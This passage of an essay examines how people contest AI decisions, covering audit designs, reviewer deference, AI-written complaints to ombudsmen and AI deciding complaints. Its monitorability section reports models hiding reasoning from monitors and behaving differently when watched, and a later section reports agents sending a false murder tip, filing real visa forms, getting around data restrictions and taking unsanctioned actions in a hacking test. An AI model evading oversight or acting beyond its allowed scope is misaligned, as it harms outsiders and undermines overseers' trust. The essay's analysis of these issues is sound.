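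Each operator would have an equal chance of receiving any of the eight combinations, so every operator would contribute to all three comparisons. The outcome would be the error rate in a new random sample some months later. Every operator would have to correct the individual mistakes the auditors found, whichever letter it received.

If 10 percent of decisions are wrong at the start, a fall of 62 percent, like the one after public complaints in China, would be easy to detect. With 20 audited decisions per operator, about 50 operators would give a four-in-five chance of finding it. A fall of a quarter, closer to the effect of private complaints, would take about 400. (Both figures assume a correlation of 0.05 between the errors of any one operator.)

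Ombudsmen could run a simpler experiment. An office that can fully investigate only half of its borderline complaints could choose that half by lottery and send the rest back to the institution with a standard letter. A year later, auditors would compare how the institutions in each group were treating other people with the same problem. A legal charity with more suitable clients than lawyers could also choose its clients by lottery. If each institution faced only one such case, the comparison would show whether giving one client a lawyer changes the rule for everyone else.

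## Whether more capable AI makes contesting harder or easier

Auditors in experiments like these have to recognise wrong decisions, and so does anyone who hears an appeal. This gets harder as AI models improve, because the model may be right more often than the person checking it.

### When the system is usually right

Suppose a system decides whether people qualify for a benefit, and is right 98 percent of the time. A reviewer who reads the same files without seeing the system's answers is right 90 percent of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. Out of 10,000 decisions, they would do as follows:

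| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System right | 8,820 | 980 |
| System wrong | 180 | 20 |

The system and the reviewer disagree in 1,160 cases, and the system is right in 980 of them, or about 84 percent. Deferring to the system is reasonable on average, because always following the reviewer would produce 1,000 wrong decisions instead of 200. But deferring leaves all 200 errors uncorrected, including the 180 she noticed.

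A more accurate AI system makes fewer wrong decisions, but the people affected by them have a harder time convincing anyone, because objections to the system are less believable. For example, a system that is right 99.8 percent of the time could also be right in 98 percent of the decisions people dispute.

Appeals differ from routine checks because people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose the system was wrong in 200 of 1,000 appealed cases, and the reviewer errs 10 percent of the time. She would correctly object to 180 of the wrong decisions and mistakenly object to 80 of the 800 right ones, so she would be right in 69 percent of the disagreements. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, her opinion should prevail whenever the share of wrong decisions among the appeals is higher than her error rate.

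A complaint can give the reviewer evidence that the AI system did not have. Suppose a system refuses 10,000 people, 200 of them wrongly, and 120 of those 200 can produce a document missing from their file, such as proof that they repaid a debt. Of the 9,800 people rightly refused, 98 can produce something similar. A refusal then has a 2 percent chance of being wrong before the reviewer sees such a document and a 55 percent chance afterwards. The system's low error rate is not a reason to dismiss the document, because that rate covers all refusals, and most of the people refused have no such document.

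### How people review AI decisions

Real reviewers usually see the system's answer first. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI advice, people chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, people followed them up to about 90 percent of the time. A reviewer who deferred this often would catch far fewer than 180 of the 200 errors in the table.

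People can also trust a good system too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult cases to diagnose, and those who could consult GPT-4 often did not use its better answers. Their median score was 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for doctors without GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

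Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI alone, and to hurt when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, human review gives less protection as models improve, even though some laws treat it as the main safeguard.

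None of these experiments tested an appeal, in which a person tells the reviewer what she thinks went wrong. Her complaint might make reviewers more alert, or they might assume she is complaining only because the decision went against her. An agency could test this by adding decisions it knows are wrong to its reviewers' ordinary work and attaching complaints to only some of them. Reviewers could also write down their own answer before seeing the system's, though this takes longer and they would still have to settle the disagreements.

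### Reasons that nobody writes down

Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. When such a model decides a case, this text is the closest equivalent to a caseworker's notes, and an ombudsman could read it to check whether the model considered a claimant's letter.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studies written reasoning mainly to catch AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) before they do harm. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected.

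*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports on tests in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

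Deciding whether somebody qualifies for a benefit is often simpler than a 40-minute competition problem. A model could presumably do it without writing out its reasoning, and an explanation it produced later might not match how it reached the decision. However, these tests used mathematics, which is very different from benefit claims, and they measured what models can do, which may differ from what they usually do.

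Many scoring models never wrote down reasons, so less is lost if written reasoning becomes less informative. Rotterdam's model did not, but reporters could still find out what raised Pepita Ceelie's score by changing her details one at a time. Stewart's proposed right to query a system works the same way, and would become more useful if written reasoning told claimants less. The new difficulty is that a model's answers to a claimant's tests might not match its answers in ordinary use, because 凤凰网科技 reports that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether someone was monitoring them.

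### Complaints written with AI

People affected by AI systems can use AI models too. Solicitor News' *LSB warns of consumer protection gap in AI legal services* reports that about 32 percent of adults in England and Wales who have a legal problem get no professional help, often because of the cost or because they do not know where to go. A chatbot may be the only source of advice these people have.

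The best recent figures on how people use AI to complain come from a survey of 2,196 adults commissioned by the Legal Ombudsman (LeO), which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales (Rose, 2026, *LeO*). In the previous year, 22 percent had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service, and 54 percent of these had used an AI tool to help. Three quarters of those who used AI agreed that it helped them understand the process and feel more confident about complaining.

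Some survey respondents had asked an AI whether they should complain at all. Of these, 47 percent said it had influenced them not to, and 32 percent said it had influenced them to go ahead. AI may therefore not increase the number of complaints, as is commonly assumed. The survey doesn't show whether the people who gave up had weak cases. Advice to drop a hopeless case saves the person trouble, but when a chatbot dissuades someone who was wrongly refused, the error goes uncounted.

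AI also helps some groups more than others. Among people who had made or considered a complaint, 70 percent of those under 35 used AI, compared with 16 percent of those over 55. Use was also higher among people with more education and income. The patients in the nH Predict lawsuit, many of them old and ill, are among those least likely to benefit unless a relative uses AI for them.

LeO also reviewed 200 of its own files and found signs of AI use in 51 percent. The signs included heavy use of bold text, unsubstantiated legal references, and complaints with no clear request. Rose reports that LeO saw "a possible relationship" between heavier AI use and complaints that were harder to resolve. This is partly a result of LeO's method, because invented laws are easy to spot but a short, accurate letter written with AI looks like any other good letter.

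LeO has no figures on whether people who use AI win more often. A high success rate among them would not show that AI helps, since most appeals in some systems, such as Medicare Advantage, succeed anyway. An insurer could test the effect by offering AI help to a random half of the patients it denies coverage and a human adviser to the rest.

### More letters for the same staff

Complaint bodies have become busier. The Legal Ombudsman received 14,259 new complaints in the year to March 2026, 37 percent more than the year before. *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Ombudsman had a record number in 2025 and connects the surge with chatbots. In New Zealand, Chief Ombudsman John Allen said that investigators were seeing more complaints that seemed to be AI-generated and that some took a long time to handle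 because they lacked focus (Office of the Ombudsman, *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information*, 2026).

It is unclear how much of this increase AI caused. LeO thinks poor service ultimately drives demand, and worse service would produce more complaints even if nobody used a chatbot.

There is better evidence that AI adds work to each complaint. Marc Harris, the chief operating officer of Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, says that AI can help people with language difficulties or neurodevelopmental conditions explain what happened. But in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (2026), he also describes professional representatives who answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages, many of them wrong, while charging their clients significant fees. In a small sample of cases, up to a third of replies to the service's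 initial assessments seemed to rely heavily on AI. Some letters cite laws and past decisions that don't exist, and staff have to check every citation.

Firms that receive complaints object to the same imbalance. *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation* (Buck, 2026) has a title that describes a real problem, though Buck heads a financial company, which has its own reasons to want fewer complaints. Suppose an office receives 40 cases a week and can close 40. If complaints rise by 37 percent and staffing stays the same, the backlog grows by about 15 cases a week. After a year, about 770 cases are waiting, and a new complainant waits about 19 weeks before anyone opens her file.

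More complaints can also make each one less convincing. If AI added 100 justified appeals and 2,000 unjustified ones to the 1,000 appeals of which 200 were justified, only 300 of the 3,100 would be justified. That is 9.7 percent, which is below the reviewer's error rate of 10 percent. An office that followed her judgment would get 310 cases wrong, while one that rejected everything would get 300 wrong. The office would have a better excuse for rejecting every appeal, even though the number of justified ones had risen from 200 to 300.

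This is a reason to ask for facts, since the calculation assumes that the reviewer has only the original file. On a form with a length limit, people could state which fact is wrong, what proves it and what they want done. AI is good at helping people fill in such a form. The Legal Ombudsman's *Data Subject Access Requests, complex complaints and AI* (2026) advises law firms on handling complicated AI-drafted complaints, and Ireland's communications regulator, ComReg (2026), has published guidance on AI in dispute resolution. A strict limit would keep out some people whose problem really is complicated, so the office would need to let them add more.

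People who follow bad AI advice may have nowhere to complain. Harris warns that consumers probably cannot turn to the Financial Ombudsman Service if an AI platform's financial advice proves wrong. Solicitor News reports that AI legal services for consumers largely lack standards of their own, and that clear complaint procedures are among their weakest points.

### AI that decides complaints

An office that receives more complaints than its staff can read may want an AI model to read them. If the model decides 98 percent of complaints correctly and the staff 90 percent, then having the staff decide 1,000 complaints instead of the model would cause delay and about 80 more mistakes.

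Ombudsmen have mostly refused to let AI decide complaints. The European Ombudsman's *Artificial intelligence* rules out using AI to take decisions, make recommendations, assess whether a complaint is admissible or decide which complaints come first. It allows AI to help with specific tasks, but staff remain responsible for the result. Harris promises that decisions at the Financial Ombudsman Service will remain human. According to the Ombuds Blog (2026), the International Ombudsman Institute, an association of more than 200 public ombudsman offices, adopted an ethics guide in May 2026 under which technology should support human judgment without replacing it.

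In October 2026 ombudsmen also got a code of practice for their own use of technology, the European Ombudsman's *The Code of Good Practice for Ombudsmen Institutions* (2026). How well any such rule works depends on what counts as a decision. The Legal Ombudsman's *An update on LeO’s digital transformation strategy* (2026) reports that the office has automated part of the sorting of incoming cases and begun using an AI tool that supports decision-writing. A person still decides, but someone who starts from a finished draft is in much the same position as the people in Wilson and colleagues' experiment who saw a recommendation before they chose.

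The order in which complaints are handled also matters, because a courier whose account is suspended may give up during a 19-week wait. An automated triage system that put his complaint at the back of the queue would affect him greatly even if it didn't decide the complaint. This is a good reason for the European Ombudsman's ban on AI prioritisation, though the ban also rules out using AI to find urgent cases in a long queue.

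The strongest reason for caution is that the reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the model it reviews. Two models from the same developer, or trained on similar data, may misread the same document in the same way. If the first model makes 200 errors and the second repeats 80 percent of them, the second catches only 40, however accurate it is overall. An independent human who is right 90 percent of the time would catch 180. Before deciding what to automate, a complaint body could measure this overlap on cases whose right answer it already knows.

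One compromise would let AI grant complaints but not reject them. If the model found that the courier's phone had recorded the wrong door, the platform could restore his account at once. Every other case would go to a person, and staff would have more time for the difficult ones. This would also encourage false complaints, so it is better suited to decisions that are easy to reverse than to large payments.

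The *Letter of Concern* (2026), from the Netherlands' ombudsman, warns that authorities can struggle when their systems "trust computers more than citizens". Dutch parents accused of childcare benefit fraud already experienced this with a fairly simple risk model. A complaint body that relied on the same kind of system would not give them a second opinion.

### People harmed by agents they never used

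So far the affected person at least knows which institution made the decision, but an AI agent can also affect people who have no connection with its operator.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts that the model filled in the form and indicated that it might know something about a real case. The police found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

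The police looked for the tip only because Anthropic told them about it on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent it. Until then, neither the police nor the victim's family could have complained, because they did not know the model had sent it. If the tip had looked more convincing, detectives might have spent days on it or questioned someone who had nothing to do with the murder, and that person would have had no reason to suspect an AI company.

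Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites and got around restrictions on data, and judges that the impact was minimal. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 attempts during an AISI test of its hacking ability (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

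Outsiders learn about most of these incidents only if the developer finds them in its own records and discloses them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three. A fourth was in transcripts that the search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). It notified everyone affected. Outsiders could not have run such a search, and they cannot check that it was complete.

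The channels that AI developers offer to people who do not use their products do not help a family find out who sent a false tip about a relative's murder. After a dispute with Italy's data protection authority in 2023, OpenAI set up a form that lets people in Europe, including those who have never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their personal data for training. Other channels let researchers report flaws in a model. A police department also gets more attention from developers than a family would. Philadelphia police officials met representatives of Anthropic after the department received a false tip, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

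A useful channel would let anyone submit a web address, a time and a copy of what they received, and require developers to search their records for a match. Agents could also identify themselves when they fill in a form, so the recipient knows whom to ask. Neither measure would help with an agent someone runs on their own computer, because the developer has no record of what it did.

The pressure to disclose currently comes from government. Cross reports that a White House task force told AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately and called this "not optional". But companies can only disclose behaviour they have detected, and Anthropic took most of the summer to find, or at least to report, the Philadelphia tip.

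### Institutions that need people less

The harm from an agent may be an accident that its developer would gladly prevent, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a deeper problem. It argues that governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions lose less by ignoring people. This can happen without anyone intending it or any AI model disobeying its operator, because each company automates to keep up with its competitors and each government wants the growth that follows.

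In Clark and colleagues' game, replacing people with AI would lower L, the value to the institution of keeping a person, until even people who could leave had no leverage. Acting together would also achieve less. Couriers who all log off at dinner time cannot put pressure on a platform that delivers by robot, and a government with automated police does not depend on officers who might refuse to break up a protest.

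Pepita Ceelie was already in roughly this position, because Rotterdam would have saved money if she had stopped claiming. The city still gave up its model after an audit. The Dutch government also resigned over its treatment of families who had cost it money in benefits. Auditors, journalists and voters brought about these outcomes, and their influence did not depend on the claimants being economically useful.

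This supports critics of the argument, who think votes and legal rights can protect people however little they produce. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies take great care not to offend them. Kulveit and colleagues think these protections are less secure than they look, because elections and courts also rely on people whose cooperation the state has needed. Past experience cannot settle the disagreement, because every government so far has needed many people.

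Other critics reply that ordinary people will also have capable AI to help them. A claimant's own model could read every letter from the agency, find a wrong figure and file a complaint with the proof attached, with almost no effort on her part. If it also compared her case with those of other claimants, it could make it much easier for them to find each other. This would make complaining far easier, but would not by itself give the agency a reason to act on the complaints.

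This disagreement can be tested before any state is fully automated, because some agencies will replace most of their caseworkers years before others do. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the agencies that automate early should become less willing to correct mistakes, even when the evidence in the complaints is just as good. Auditors could send both groups a sample of proven errors and count how many each group corrects and how many also lead to a rule change.
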